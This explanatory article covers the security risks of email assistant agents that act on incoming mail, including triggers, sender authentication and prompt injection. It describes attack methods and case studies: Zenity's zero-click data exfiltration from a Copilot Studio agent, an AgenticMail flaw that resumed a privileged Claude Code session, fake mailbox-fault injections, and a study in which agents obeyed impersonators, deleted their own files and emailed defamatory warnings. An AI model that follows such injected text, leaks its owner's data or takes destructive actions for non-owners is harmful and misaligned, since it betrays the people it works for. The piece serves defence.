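# Email assistant agents that act on incoming mail: security risks of triggers, forwarding and summaries

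## How an email agent turns an incoming message into an action

An email agent is a language model that reads a mailbox and can act on it through tools such as search, send and delete. People use these agents to sort mail, summarise long threads, pass messages to colleagues and answer routine questions. Some agents act when their user types a request, while others follow rules, which are standing instructions to take a specified action whenever an incoming message meets a condition. By late 2026 Google and Microsoft had added language models to Gmail and Outlook, mostly for summaries and drafts, and in Google's case also for sending replies.

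Email agents are exposed to attack because anyone who knows an email address can send text to it. Fraudsters have always used this, but they needed a person to read the message and fall for it. With an email agent, the message also goes to a model whose output can trigger actions. Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that makes it act against the wishes of its user or operator. A hijack occurs when a message gets the agent to take an action that the sender chose and the user did not want.

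A hypothetical garden furniture firm with a dozen employees publishes one email address for everything from orders to complaints. Its email agent follows three rules. It forwards invoices to accounts, and it summarises the unread mail for the owner at eight each morning. When a customer asks about a delivery, it looks up the order in a spreadsheet called the order sheet and sends an answer.

### From the mail service to the sent reply

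*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on email agents in real use, divides an agent into a mail service, a language model and the software connecting them. The mail service stores messages and carries out operations on them. The model receives mail and acts on it only through the connecting software, which developers call a framework or middleware. LangChain is a popular example.

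Suppose a customer emails the firm to ask where her bench is. The mail service stores her message, and its arrival is the trigger, the event that starts the agent. The trigger for the morning summary is the time of day. A message that arrives at midnight waits until eight, then goes to the model with the rest of the unread mail.

Once the trigger fires, the middleware assembles a prompt, the text from which the model will work. Wu and colleagues write what the model has in front of it at step *t* as

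Cₜ = ⟨P, I, Mₜ, Ω⟩

P is the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the agent's role and when it may use its tools. I is the user's instruction, here the rule about delivery questions. Mₜ is the mail retrieved so far, including headers and attachments. It can be empty, and it is the only one of the four parts that a stranger writes into. Ω is the set of tools available to the agent.

The model outputs either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software carries out. In the bench example, the first tool call requests the customer's row in the order sheet. The middleware fetches the row, adds it to the context and runs the model again, which is why the notation includes a step number. The next tool call creates a draft with the delivery date, and the one after that sends it. At every step, the action is either an available email operation or ⊥, Wu and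 colleagues' symbol for a refusal or a harmless text reply.

The same instruction can therefore lead to different actions depending on what mail the agent has retrieved. Wu and colleagues add that the action also depends on what the model infers about the mailbox's condition, such as whether a delivery has failed or storage has run out. The model infers this from the text in its context, and the attack by Wu and colleagues forges reports of such problems.

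In the last step, the mail service receives an authenticated request to send a message from the firm's account. The request looks the same whether the owner's rule or text in a stranger's email caused it. Telling the two apart therefore requires an earlier check or a separate control on what the account may send.

### Fixed filters and conditions that a model judges

For decades, mail programs have offered filters that compare fixed fields of a message, such as the sender's address, the words in the subject line or the presence of an attachment, with values the user has set. Google Workspace Studio, a tool for automating work across Gmail, Drive and Google's other office programs, offers both these filters and rules that use a model to judge whether a message's meaning meets a condition.

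Google's *Guide to Starters & Steps in Workspace Studio* describes a flow, Studio's name for an automation, as one starter followed by one or more steps. The starter is the trigger, either a schedule or an event such as new mail. The email starter can run on every message or only on those that match chosen criteria, such as sender, recipient, words, subject, attachment and size. In an example from Google's *Create a flow from scratch*, a flow starts whenever the word "Invoice" appears in the subject or body of an email, then drafts a reply.

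For the furniture firm, that filter would miss a bill headed "Amount due" and catch a newsletter about invoicing software. Studio has two steps that can refine a condition after the flow has started. The "Check if" step applies an operator such as "contains" or "starts with" to text. The "Decide" step asks Gemini, Google's family of language models, a question and gets back true or false. The ready-made questions include whether a message is urgent and whether it requires a response. Google's *Tips to use AI steps in flows* recommends "Decide" for subjective or complex conditions, such as an angry tone.

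Users can also describe the whole rule in plain language. 9to5Google's *Google launches Workspace Studio to create automated Gemini-powered agents*, a report on the December 2025 launch, quotes a rule that labels any email containing a question for the user and sends a chat notification. Gemini determines which emails contain questions. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California gives its staff a comparable rule for record-keeping. LBNL's *Automatically Label Email Records Using Google Workspace Studio* describes a flow that runs on every incoming email, checks it against the definition of an email record, and adds a label if it fits. No fixed filter screens the email first, so the model processes messages from any stranger. The worst direct outcome is a wrong label, so this particular flow is of little concern.

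A sender can satisfy a fixed filter by including the right word, but cannot change the comparison the filter makes. When a model judges the condition, it processes the message together with the owner's question, so the sender can sway the result by writing sentences about how the message should be classified. This vulnerability comes from the same flexibility that lets the model recognise an invoice without the word "invoice".

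Putting a fixed filter first limits which messages reach the model. A condition on the sender limits them most, provided that the sender's address is genuine. But once a message has passed the filter, a later step may still send its full text to Gemini.

In Studio that handover happens through variables. A variable is a placeholder that a later step fills with information from an earlier one. Google's examples include the sender of the message that started the flow and Gemini's response to a prompt. Variables are necessary because Gemini doesn't otherwise receive information from the other steps. Google warns that a prompt asking for a professional reply to "the email" will fail because it doesn't specify which email. The user therefore inserts a variable, and when the flow runs, the software replaces it with the text of the message. The prompt then contains both the user's instructions and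 the sender's words.

A flow is still more constrained than the agents that Wu and colleagues describe. The user sets the steps of a flow in advance, and the model fills in a verdict or a passage of text. A message that makes "Decide" return the wrong verdict can send the flow down the wrong branch, but it cannot add a step. In an agent where the model picks each tool call as it goes, a message can influence which tools run, in what order and with what contents.

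Flows have quickly gained new capabilities. According to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), Studio could at first draft an email, for instance, but not send one on its own. That announcement, dated 17 August 2026, introduced steps that act without the user. On 2 September, Google (2026) announced "Reply to email", a step that automatically sends replies within an existing thread. It became available from 14 September. If the furniture firm had built its delivery rule in Studio in the spring, each answer would have waited as a draft for someone to read. Since mid-September, the answer can go straight to the customer unless an administrator has switched the step off or requires approval for it.

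### Summaries that start without a request

Studio has a template for the firm's morning summary. In Google's introductory tutorial, a schedule starts the flow every weekday morning, Gemini summarizes the previous day's unread mail, and a variable inserts the summary into a chat message to the user. Gmail also produces summaries without a flow. In November 2026, Google (2026) began extending its AI Overviews, which summarize long email threads and appear above them, to all adult users of its workplace accounts. The feature is on by default, but users and administrators can turn it off.

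Outlook has moved in the same direction, but less steadily. Microsoft (2025) announced that Copilot, its AI assistant, would summarize emails and attachments with one click. In April 2026 Microsoft paused the rollout on the web, Mac and desktop versions but continued it on phones. By September the newest Outlook was producing summaries unprompted. Redmond (2026), in *New Outlook's Copilot-Driven Summaries*, describes a morning briefing and a nightly wrap-up, and thinks having both is too much. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft Today*, reports that in late November Microsoft previewed another briefing, called Today, which uses email, calendar and chats to pick out priorities.

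Microsoft is withdrawing "Prioritize My Inbox", a Copilot feature that ranked mail by importance. It judged relevance from the user's past behaviour and accepted personal prompts with an example of a high-priority email, so it closely resembled a "Decide" step. Windows Central's *Outlook is about to lose this Copilot-powered inbox feature* reports that the retirement began on 26 October 2026 and will finish by the end of March 2027. Microsoft said it was retiring the feature to simplify Outlook and did not mention security.

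A user who clicks to summarise a message has chosen that message and has probably glanced at who sent it. A scheduled briefing covers whatever has come in, so a stranger can get a message into the summary just by sending it before the briefing runs.

### One stream of text

A person can easily see that the owner's rule is an instruction and the incoming message is the material to apply it to. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that this distinction does not exist inside the model, which would explain how a message can influence it. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the piece in December 2025. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the previous ones. It receives the developer's instructions, the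 owner's rule and the customer's email as a single sequence of tokens. The middleware can put a heading or tags around the email, but these are also tokens in the same sequence.

The title refers to SQL injection, an older weakness in websites. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Careless sites used to paste a visitor's form entry straight into a query, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the entry to the database separately, as a value that is never interpreted as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because they have no separate channel for data. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give instructions priority over data, or by marking which part of the prompt is data, but neither method guarantees that the model won't follow instructions hidden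 in the data.

David C therefore suggests a different comparison, with a "confused deputy". This is security engineers' term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. The furniture firm's agent can read the order sheet and send mail in the firm's name, so a stranger who can do neither could try to get the agent to do both by emailing it. A conventional confused deputy can be repaired, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to reduce the likelihood of such misuse and the damage it can do.

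This argument is based on how the models work, and does not show how often injections succeed. Many attempts fail. Wu and colleagues point out that an injected instruction has to compete with the system prompt and the user's task, and that safety training makes models likely to refuse an openly harmful request. These obstacles make an attack less likely to succeed, but they do not give the owner the assurance that a parameterised query gives a programmer.

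### What the attacker controls, and what the agent may do

A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to know and control. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's email address and can send messages to it, but controls only the content of those messages. The attacker has not broken into the victim's device, mail account or mail server, and cannot change the system prompt, the user's instructions or the software that runs the agent.

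These assumptions are modest for a business, because its email address is usually on its website. The attacker does not need to know the firm's rules, although some are easy to guess. Anyone who asks about a delivery and gets a fluent answer within a minute can infer that an agent is probably reading the mail.

The agent's permissions limit the damage an attacker can do. Wu and colleagues reduce the actions an attacker can trigger through a hijacked agent to five basic operations. They do not claim that the list covers everything a general-purpose agent can do. For example, it does not include reading the firm's order sheet.

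| Operation | What it does | Where the invented firm needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Output content | Shows the user the content of an email | Morning summary |
| Search | Finds messages by criteria such as subject, sender or time | Collecting mail for the summary |
| Draft | Creates an unsent message with recipient, subject and body | Invoices and delivery answers |
| Send | Sends an existing draft | Invoices and delivery answers |
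| Delete | Removes a chosen message | Nowhere |

Forwarding is not one of these five operations, so an agent built from them forwards an invoice by drafting a message that contains it and then sending the draft. The model fills in the recipient along with the other fields, and the owner intends the recipient to be the accounts department. Unless ordinary software sets that address, the owner is relying on the model to write it correctly every time, with a stranger's text in its context.

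The security risk depends more on which operations an agent can combine than on any single operation. An agent that can search, draft and send can exfiltrate private data, meaning move it to a place the attacker can read, by finding a message, copying it and mailing it out. Without "send", the agent can't mail the data out itself, but a hurried employee may still approve a draft with the wrong recipient. An agent that can only output content can't send mail, but it can still give its user a false account of what a message said.

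David C suggests estimating the risk by assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. At the firm, a stranger with that access could search the mailbox, read every customer's entry in the order sheet and write to anyone as the company. The risk includes access that the owner granted but the rules don't use, so if the owner ticked every box when connecting the agent, the stranger could also delete mail.

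Default settings can make that access wider than an owner would expect. In Studio's general-purpose Gemini steps, the model can by default use the web and all the Workspace content the user can open, including email, chats, calendar and files that others have shared. The user can narrow these sources. For flows whose output goes to outsiders, Google advises putting Gemini's response in a draft or a protected document and sharing it by hand after review. The controls announced in August 2026 apply the principle of least privilege to the whole flow, so it runs with access to only the data and tools its task needs instead of everything its owner can do. At launch, the controls covered only new flows. Google said support for existing flows would come later but gave no date.

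## Triggers: who can start the agent, and with what message

A user who asks an agent for a summary is there to read it and can open the original message if the summary looks odd. An agent that runs whenever mail arrives works without a user present, and the sender decides when it starts. At the furniture firm, someone who wants a reply to go out unchecked can write at three in the morning on a bank holiday, and can send another message if the first one fails.

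Retrying helps an attacker a great deal. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal they fixed for the test. If each message succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each message has a 2 per cent chance of working (*p* = 0.02), a sender who tries a hundred times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but in practice a message that fails once will probably fail again. The sender can change the wording each time, though, and if the agent replies, can learn from the replies which wordings come closer to working.

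Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents without programming. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, its triggers send the agent a payload, a block of text with details of the event. The agent's maker can add instructions to the payload, and the agent follows these along with its general instructions. An email trigger can therefore mix a stranger's words with the maker's instructions, as a variable does in Google's Workspace Studio. Each payload also counts towards the customer's bill, and Microsoft may throttle an agent whose triggers fire too often, so a stranger could run up costs or stall the agent by sending a lot of mail.

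The trigger runs on the maker's credentials. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* warns that this might let people reach data they aren't authorised to see, and Copilot Studio shows makers a similar warning before they publish. Microsoft (2026) lists agents that run on the maker's credentials among ten common misconfigurations, yet its documentation requires those credentials for agents that run unattended. The maker can read a step-by-step record of what the agent did, but only afterwards. Wu and colleagues found that many email products support such fully automated workflows. They consider this mode the most exposed to attack, because a hijacked agent can keep acting in the mailbox without anyone's approval.

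### A customer-service agent that any email could start

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent monitored an inbox for customers' requests, looked up each customer's earlier dealings with the firm, and emailed the consultant best suited to the case, all without an employee taking part. The security company Zenity built a simplified replica and attacked it. Zenity Labs' two-part account, *AgentFlayer*, begins with what an attacker could learn knowing only the inbox's address.

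Every new email triggered the replica. It had a knowledge file listing which representative handled which customer, a tool for fetching records from the customer database Salesforce, and a tool for sending mail. The furniture firm's agent has much the same parts, but uses the order sheet instead of Salesforce.

Zenity's attacker first sent an email with injected instructions to reply with the names of the agent's knowledge sources, and the agent did. In a second, very similar email, the attacker asked for the agent's tools. The agent listed them in its reply, including an internal search tool that Copilot Studio uses. The attacker now knew the file's name and which tool fetched customer records.

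In the second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the attacker used those names. One email got the agent to send back the whole knowledge file. The file in the replica had only about ten rows, but Zenity puts the limit at about a hundred rows per email. Another email told the agent to fetch records from Salesforce, and the agent replied with dozens of complete customer records, as many as fitted into one message. The attack was zero-click, meaning it needed no click or other mistake by the victim.

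The attacker could read the results because the model chose the recipient of each reply. Microsoft's list of misconfigurations includes letting an agent decide at run time where a message goes and what it contains.

Zenity shows that its messages worked but gives no success rate, and it tested a replica, not McKinsey's own agent. However, Microsoft confirmed the problem on 13 March 2025. Zenity had reported it on 21 February, and Microsoft had acknowledged the report a week later. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, and Zenity tested it the next day and found that it worked. On 28 April Microsoft paid a bounty of $8,000 and rated the flaw critical.

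Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that tries to recognise injections and block them before they reach the agent. Zenity thinks this cannot be enough, because an attacker can reword the same instruction, change its tone or translate it. It compares the fix to adding one malware sample to a blocklist.

*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an Office 365 for IT Pros commentary aimed at people who run Microsoft's office software, expresses an "instinctive" suspicion of security researchers' reports but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. It agrees that the underlying problem remains, and says administrators would probably miss such an attack in their logs because the one record showing customer data leaving would be among many ordinary ones.

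Zenity advises makers to name the exact addresses that can trigger an agent. This is good advice for an agent that takes orders from staff, but it does not suit an inbox meant for customer mail, which both McKinsey and the furniture firm had. The firm could restrict its invoice rule to known suppliers, but its delivery rule has to accept mail from anyone who might be a customer.

### An inbox that resumed a privileged session

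The AgenticMail software gives AI agents their own email addresses. Its bridge inbox connects to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands and change files on its operator's computer. Claude Code normally asks for permission before risky steps, but when mail reached the bridge inbox, AgenticMail could resume the operator's last session with those checks switched off. It copied the sender's address, the subject and up to 600 characters of the message into the prompt.

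NVD's *CVE-2026-57495 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that this code never checked whether the sender was the operator. The part of AgenticMail that handled emailed answers to the agent's questions did check, and it rejected every answer if the operator had not set an address. According to Wiz's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h*, which carries the full security advisory, a comment beside that check warned that the origin of incoming mail was untrusted. The developers therefore knew of the danger but guarded against it only in the less powerful of the two places.

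AgenticMail required a secret key from the relay that passed mail to it. The key proved that a message had come through the relay, but not who had written it.

The advisory also describes a weakness in how AgenticMail released outgoing mail held for approval. The operator could approve a held message by replying to a notification. The software matched the reply to the notification by the notification's identifier but did not check who sent the reply, so an outsider who had the identifier could have approved the message.

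The missing check affected every installation of the older versions, but a serious attack was possible only if the operator had a saved session less than 24 hours old, outside mail could reach the bridge inbox, and the model followed the injected text. A stranger could then run commands on the operator's computer and copy files from it. The severity scores reflect the uncertainty. The NVD entry rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10 (high), while GitLab's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h* (2026) rates it 5.9 (medium) under an older version of the same scoring system.

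The advisory, published in June 2026, suggested delivering mail from other senders as usual but not resuming the session for it. New versions of AgenticMail fix the flaw. Ignoring strangers' messages has no downside on a channel meant for the operator's own orders, unlike in the firm's public inbox.

### Meeting or avoiding a rule with ordinary words

The attacks on Zenity's replica and AgenticMail work only if the model follows a stranger's instructions. A sender can also trigger a rule by writing a message that matches its conditions.

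The furniture firm's rule forwards invoices to accounts. A fraudster sends the firm a bill for teak oil it never ordered, with an invoice number, a due date and an account to pay into. The model judges whether the message is an invoice and correctly decides that it is, so the agent forwards it from the firm's own address. A clerk in accounts who would have been wary of an unknown sender may now assume that a colleague has already looked at the bill.

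A filter for injected instructions would miss this fraud because the message contains none. A more capable model would not help much either if it saw only the message. The fraud is detectable because the firm has no matching order for teak oil, so either the rule needs access to the purchase records or the clerk has to check them.

The delivery rule has a similar gap. Someone who knows a neighbour has ordered a bench can write in the neighbour's name and ask when it will come. The agent finds the order and replies with the date, which would be useful to a thief. The firm could have ordinary software look up orders by the sender's email address, so that the model never searches by a name anyone can type. This would prevent the problem only if the sender's address is not forged.

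An email can also make false claims about what the agent is allowed to do. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test of an email assistant whose instructions allow it to send mail when this is "appropriate", judging by the user's instructions, trusted policies and ordinary norms of communication. A second model writes realistic business emails to the assistant. These emails must not contain commands, but they mention in passing a permission that the user has not given. For example, a haulage company might write to the furniture firm as though the owner had already agreed to share the delivery schedule. If the agent has no record of such agreements outside the email, the email is its only evidence that the owner agreed.

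Other senders try to avoid triggering a rule. Suppose the owner adds a fourth rule, which holds any message announcing a change in a supplier's bank details until someone has rung the supplier. A fraudster posing as the firm's timber supplier sends a normal-looking invoice with a new account number in the usual place and doesn't mention the change. A model given only this message cannot detect that the number is new, so it classes the message as an invoice. The agent then applies the forwarding rule and sends the message to accounts instead of holding it.

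Rewording the condition only reduces one kind of error by increasing another. If the rule holds everything that mentions payment, for example, it will catch more fraud but also delay most legitimate invoices. The owner would do better to reverse the rule, so that the agent forwards an invoice only if the account number matches the one on file and holds everything else. The agent will then hold an invoice with a changed account number even if the email doesn't mention the change.

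### What a sender's address proves

Restricting a trigger to certain senders requires a way to tell who sent a message. The From line alone does not prove this, because the sending software can put any address there. Mail services therefore rely on three checks, known as SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

With SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving service checks whether the message came from a server on that list. However, it looks up the list for the domain in the return address given during delivery, which can differ from the domain in the From line.

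DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving service checks against a key published by the signing domain. Changing the signed content in transit invalidates the signature. But the signing domain can differ from the sender's domain that the recipient sees.

DMARC links these checks to the From line. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the current standard, published in May 2026. If F is the domain in the From line, S the domain that SPF checked and K the domain that signed with DKIM, then

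DMARC passes if (SPF passes and S aligns with F) or (DKIM passes and K aligns with F)

In strict mode, two domains align only if they are identical. In relaxed mode, they need only belong to the same organisational domain, so mail.timber.example aligns with timber.example. The domain's owner chooses the mode and can ask receiving services to quarantine or reject mail that fails, but the services don't have to comply. Some legitimate mail also fails, so a firm that requires a pass will sometimes reject mail from a real supplier.

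A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain in that message. Herr and Levine stress that it does not show the message to be safe or desirable. SPF and DKIM authenticate domains, so a pass does not identify a person. It also does not depend on the content, the display name or whether the domain resembles a familiar one. A fraudster can register a new domain, set up all three checks on it and pass every time.

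DMARC is therefore useful to an email agent when software combines it with an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted senders. For example, the furniture firm's agent could forward invoices only if they come from the timber supplier's exact address and pass DMARC.

| Who sends the invoice | DMARC | Address on the list | Does the agent forward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forger using the supplier's address in the From line | Fails | Yes | No |
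| A fraudster with a lookalike domain | Passes | No | No |
| A fraudster using only the supplier's display name | Passes | No | No |
| Someone logged in to the supplier's account | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier, passing on a stranger's text | Passes | Yes | Yes |

Stopping a forger takes both a sender allowlist and email authentication, and some agent software has checked only the allowlist. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27020 · Crates.Io · Zeptoclaw* (2026) describes this flaw in ZeptoClaw, an agent program that takes input by email. ZeptoClaw compared the From address with its allowlist but ignored the results of SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Where the mail service's own checks were weak, a forger needed only to guess an address on the list. The recommended fix is to require a DMARC pass, or an equivalent result, before consulting the list. AgenticMail's operator check, which was missing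 from one of the two places described earlier, also compares the From address, so it too needs a mail service that rejects forgeries.

An attacker may even bypass the mail system. Some agent software is notified of new mail through a webhook, a web address to which the mail service posts a notice of each message. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-57435 · Praisonai · Agentmail* (2026) reports that PraisonAI AgentMail, a separate product from AgenticMail, did not verify the signature on these notices. Outsiders could post forged notices naming any sender, which defeated the allowlist and blocklist. They could also get the agent to send replies to their own addresses. SPF, DKIM and DMARC could not help, because no email had passed through a mail service that would check it. Version 4.6.78 fixes this.

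A company can also set the limit for everyone. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a setting that stops Copilot from summarising or otherwise using mail from outside the organisation. The setting compares the sender's domain with the organisation's registered domains, and it also covers mail already in the mailbox. For staff who mostly need summaries of internal discussions, this removes most strangers' text and little that they need, but at the furniture firm it would block nearly all the mail the agent is meant to read.

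### Permitted senders with someone else's words

Sender checks don't help if a criminal has the password to the timber supplier's mailbox. The invoice then comes from the right server with a valid signature and an address on the list. The criminal can also read earlier correspondence and copy the supplier's usual layout and tone. In this case, the firm needs to check the payment itself, for example by comparing the account number with the one on file.

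Strangers can also get their text into mail from a trusted sender without breaking into anything. Malwarebytes' *iCloud Calendar infrastructure abused in PayPal phishing campaign* reproduces a message from August 2025, titled "Purchase Invoice", that falsely notified the recipient of a $599 PayPal charge and gave a phone number to call. The fraudsters had created an event in Apple's iCloud Calendar, typed this notice into its notes field and invited a Microsoft 365 address they controlled. Apple's servers then sent the invitation from a genuine Apple address.

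According to Bitdefender's *iCloud Calendar Exploited to Push Phishing Emails Via Apple Servers*, these messages passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The fraudsters' Microsoft 365 address forwarded the invitation to more people, probably through a mailing list, and Microsoft's forwarding system kept the authentication intact. The fraud was meant to get people to ring the number, but an email agent that trusted Apple's address would have received the same text, and a rule for invoices might well have matched it.

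Smaller businesses have the same problem with mail from their own domain. If the furniture firm's website has a contact form, the form probably emails each enquiry from the firm's domain. An allowlist that admits all internal mail will then admit whatever a visitor types into the form. A colleague who forwards a suspicious message and asks what it is about also sends a stranger's text under a trusted name.

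An allowlist is still worth having because it blocks everyone who can't write through a permitted account. The owner should keep it short, list exact addresses instead of whole domains, and leave out services that send text written by their users.

### Agents that obeyed people who were not their owners

Some agents have no fixed list of people who may give them orders and leave the model to decide. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six such agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and shared access to Discord, and they could run commands on their own virtual machines.

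The agents could start without a request. By default, a "heartbeat" prompted them every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention, such as an email to answer. But the scheduled tasks often failed, people started most of the actions, and many of the requests came through Discord. The study is therefore better evidence about whom the agents obeyed than about how mail triggers behave.

The agents obeyed most people who made requests. A researcher who did not own one of the agents, Ash, complained to it about lost emails, accused it of violating privacy and said time was running out. He then asked for a table of recent messages. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later sent the full text of nine unrelated emails.

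Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox where the researchers had planted a US Social Security number, bank details and medical information. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when the researcher asked for the email that contained it, Jarvis provided the whole message unredacted. Its refusal depended on how the request was worded. A rule denying the requester access to the owner's mail would have blocked both requests.

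Openly hostile messages were less successful. Shapira and colleagues report that an agent refused instructions hidden in encoded text or in an image, as well as more than 14 variations of text disguised as system settings. The polite requests that succeeded were more like the fake invoice and the neighbour's delivery question. The researchers did not try to measure failure rates or record every unsuccessful attempt, so the cases show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

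In one test, a researcher sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working. The researcher did not have to persuade the agent to do anything.

Impersonation had the most serious results. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access. In a later test, the same impersonation led Ash to email its whole contact list a false and defamatory warning about a named person.

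Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so that it can recognise the owner in every channel. They note that this is harder where no stable ID exists. Email has no such ID, and the nearest substitute is the owner's exact address on a message that has passed DMARC. Ordinary software can check both before the model reads anything.

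## How the text of a message steers the model

Once a message has triggered the agent and passed any check on its sender, the sender can influence the agent only through the text. The model may ignore an instruction in that text, refuse it, or carry it out alongside the user's task. Researchers first demonstrated attacks that use such instructions on email agents in mock applications, then measured them in simulated offices, and have since tested them on software that anyone can download and connect to a mailbox.

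### Mock applications and a simulated office

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone puts instructions in a web page, document or email that another person's model later reads. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Email lets an attacker deliver the text directly, rather than wait for a model to retrieve a web page.

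Greshake and colleagues built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it tools for reading and sending email, reading an address book, searching the web and saving notes. In the email test, an incoming message led the model to look up the user's contacts and send them the same message. That copy could then do the same to any agent that read it, which the researchers compared to a computer worm. The application used only prepared content and no real mailbox, so the test showed that such an attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

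Researchers have noticed that an attacker often needed only to state a goal, because the model worked out the steps itself. This helps attackers who do not know what an email agent's tools are called.

A year later, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured success rates in *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that many later studies have used. Its Workspace environment simulates an office worker's inbox, calendar and cloud drive. The agent has 24 tools and 40 possible tasks, such as summarising the day's appointments. The attacker has six possible goals, such as getting the agent to send them a security code from the mailbox. Pairing every task with every goal gives 240 tests, and three other environments, for workplace chat, travel and banking, bring the total to 629. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 tests in a later version, 560 of them in Workspace, so all the added tests are in that environment.

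After each test, ordinary software checks the simulated mailbox to see whether the attacker succeeded, for example by looking for the outgoing message. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a second model to judge the result because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

They found that wording made a large difference. The best of their four attacks presented the attacker's task as an important message that the model had to deal with before its original task. It succeeded in 45.8 per cent of tests against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Addressing the model and the user by their correct names raised the rate only to 47.7 per cent, but getting either name wrong cut it to about 23 per cent. Someone writing to the furniture firm could find the owner's name on its website but would probably have to guess the model's name, and would do better to leave that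 name out.

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried. The attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code.

### What the simulations leave out

Each AgentDojo test starts with a user's request and a fresh context. The benchmark therefore does not cover standing rules, or an agent that works through a week of mail in one session and could carry an injected instruction from one task to the next.

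Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, also found faults in the tests. Some injections overwrote information the user's task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent would have failed even if it had ignored the attacker. Some scoring rules marked a completed task as a failure because the agent had sent one message too many. Correcting such faults raised the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.87 to 72.19 per cent. These faults mostly distort the measure of how useful an agent remains under attack. The attack success rate has a more serious problem. The standard attacks rely on fixed phrases and formats, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider weak, so an agent that resists them may still be fooled by a sender who adapts the attack.

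*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences. It also found that existing benchmarks mostly set tasks whose instructions are complete from the start, whereas real agents often have to decide what to do from what they read. Under the furniture firm's delivery rule, for example, the customer's email determines which order the agent looks up and what it answers. If she asks it to copy in her husband, the agent has to decide whether to do so. An agent that ignored every request in incoming mail would be very secure in a simulation, but it would be useless to the firm because it could not answer customers.

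Newer benchmarks are starting to fill this gap. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one, AgentDyn, that has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent cannot pass by rejecting everything that looks like an instruction.

### Why a bare command often fails

When a language model generates the next token, it uses a mechanism called attention to give different weights to different parts of its context. Wang and colleagues describe prompt injection as a competition for attention, in which the injected text has to draw weight away from the system prompt. A bare command to do something else is at a disadvantage because it openly conflicts with the user's task.

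Wu and colleagues reported in *Control at Stake* (2025), the first version of their study, that simple commands to disregard earlier instructions failed in over 100 attempts against an email agent running on GPT-4. They then wrote a longer message that imitated a system prompt and claimed that the user had forgotten the account's password and was writing from another address. This approach succeeded in 1,271 of 1,920 attempts (66.20 per cent) across twelve models.

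The success rate depended on the attacker's goal. The agents gave the user false content in 78 per cent of attempts but sent an email in only 55 per cent. Some of the stronger models asked the user to confirm before sending, although the attacker had told them not to.

This attack still depended on a false claim of authority, which a model can learn to distrust. For the 2026 revision, *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu and colleagues devised an attack that exploits the model's understanding of the mailbox instead of falsely claiming the user's authority.

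### A false fault and its repair

Besides the system prompt P, the user's instruction I, the retrieved mail Mₜ and the tools Ω, the new attack involves the inferred mailbox state Eₜ, which is the model's working assumption about whether the mailbox is in order. In simplified form,

Eₜ = g(Mₜ)

aₜ = f(P, I, Mₜ, Eₜ, Ω)

where aₜ is the agent's next action. Here g stands for how the model infers the state from the mail, and f for how it chooses an action. Nobody programs these as separate functions, and both happen inside the model as it processes the text.

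Suppose the furniture firm's owner asks the agent to read her the latest email. If nothing in the mail suggests a fault, the obvious action is to read it to her. But suppose the email is a fake technical notice from a stranger, who claims that the mailbox has stopped synchronising and gives a recovery procedure that includes sending copies of some billing emails to an outside address. If the model accepts this claim, Eₜ changes from "working" to "faulty". P and I stay the same, but the model now infers that it must repair the mailbox before it can do what the owner asked. It finds the billing emails, sends the copies, and then reads her the message.

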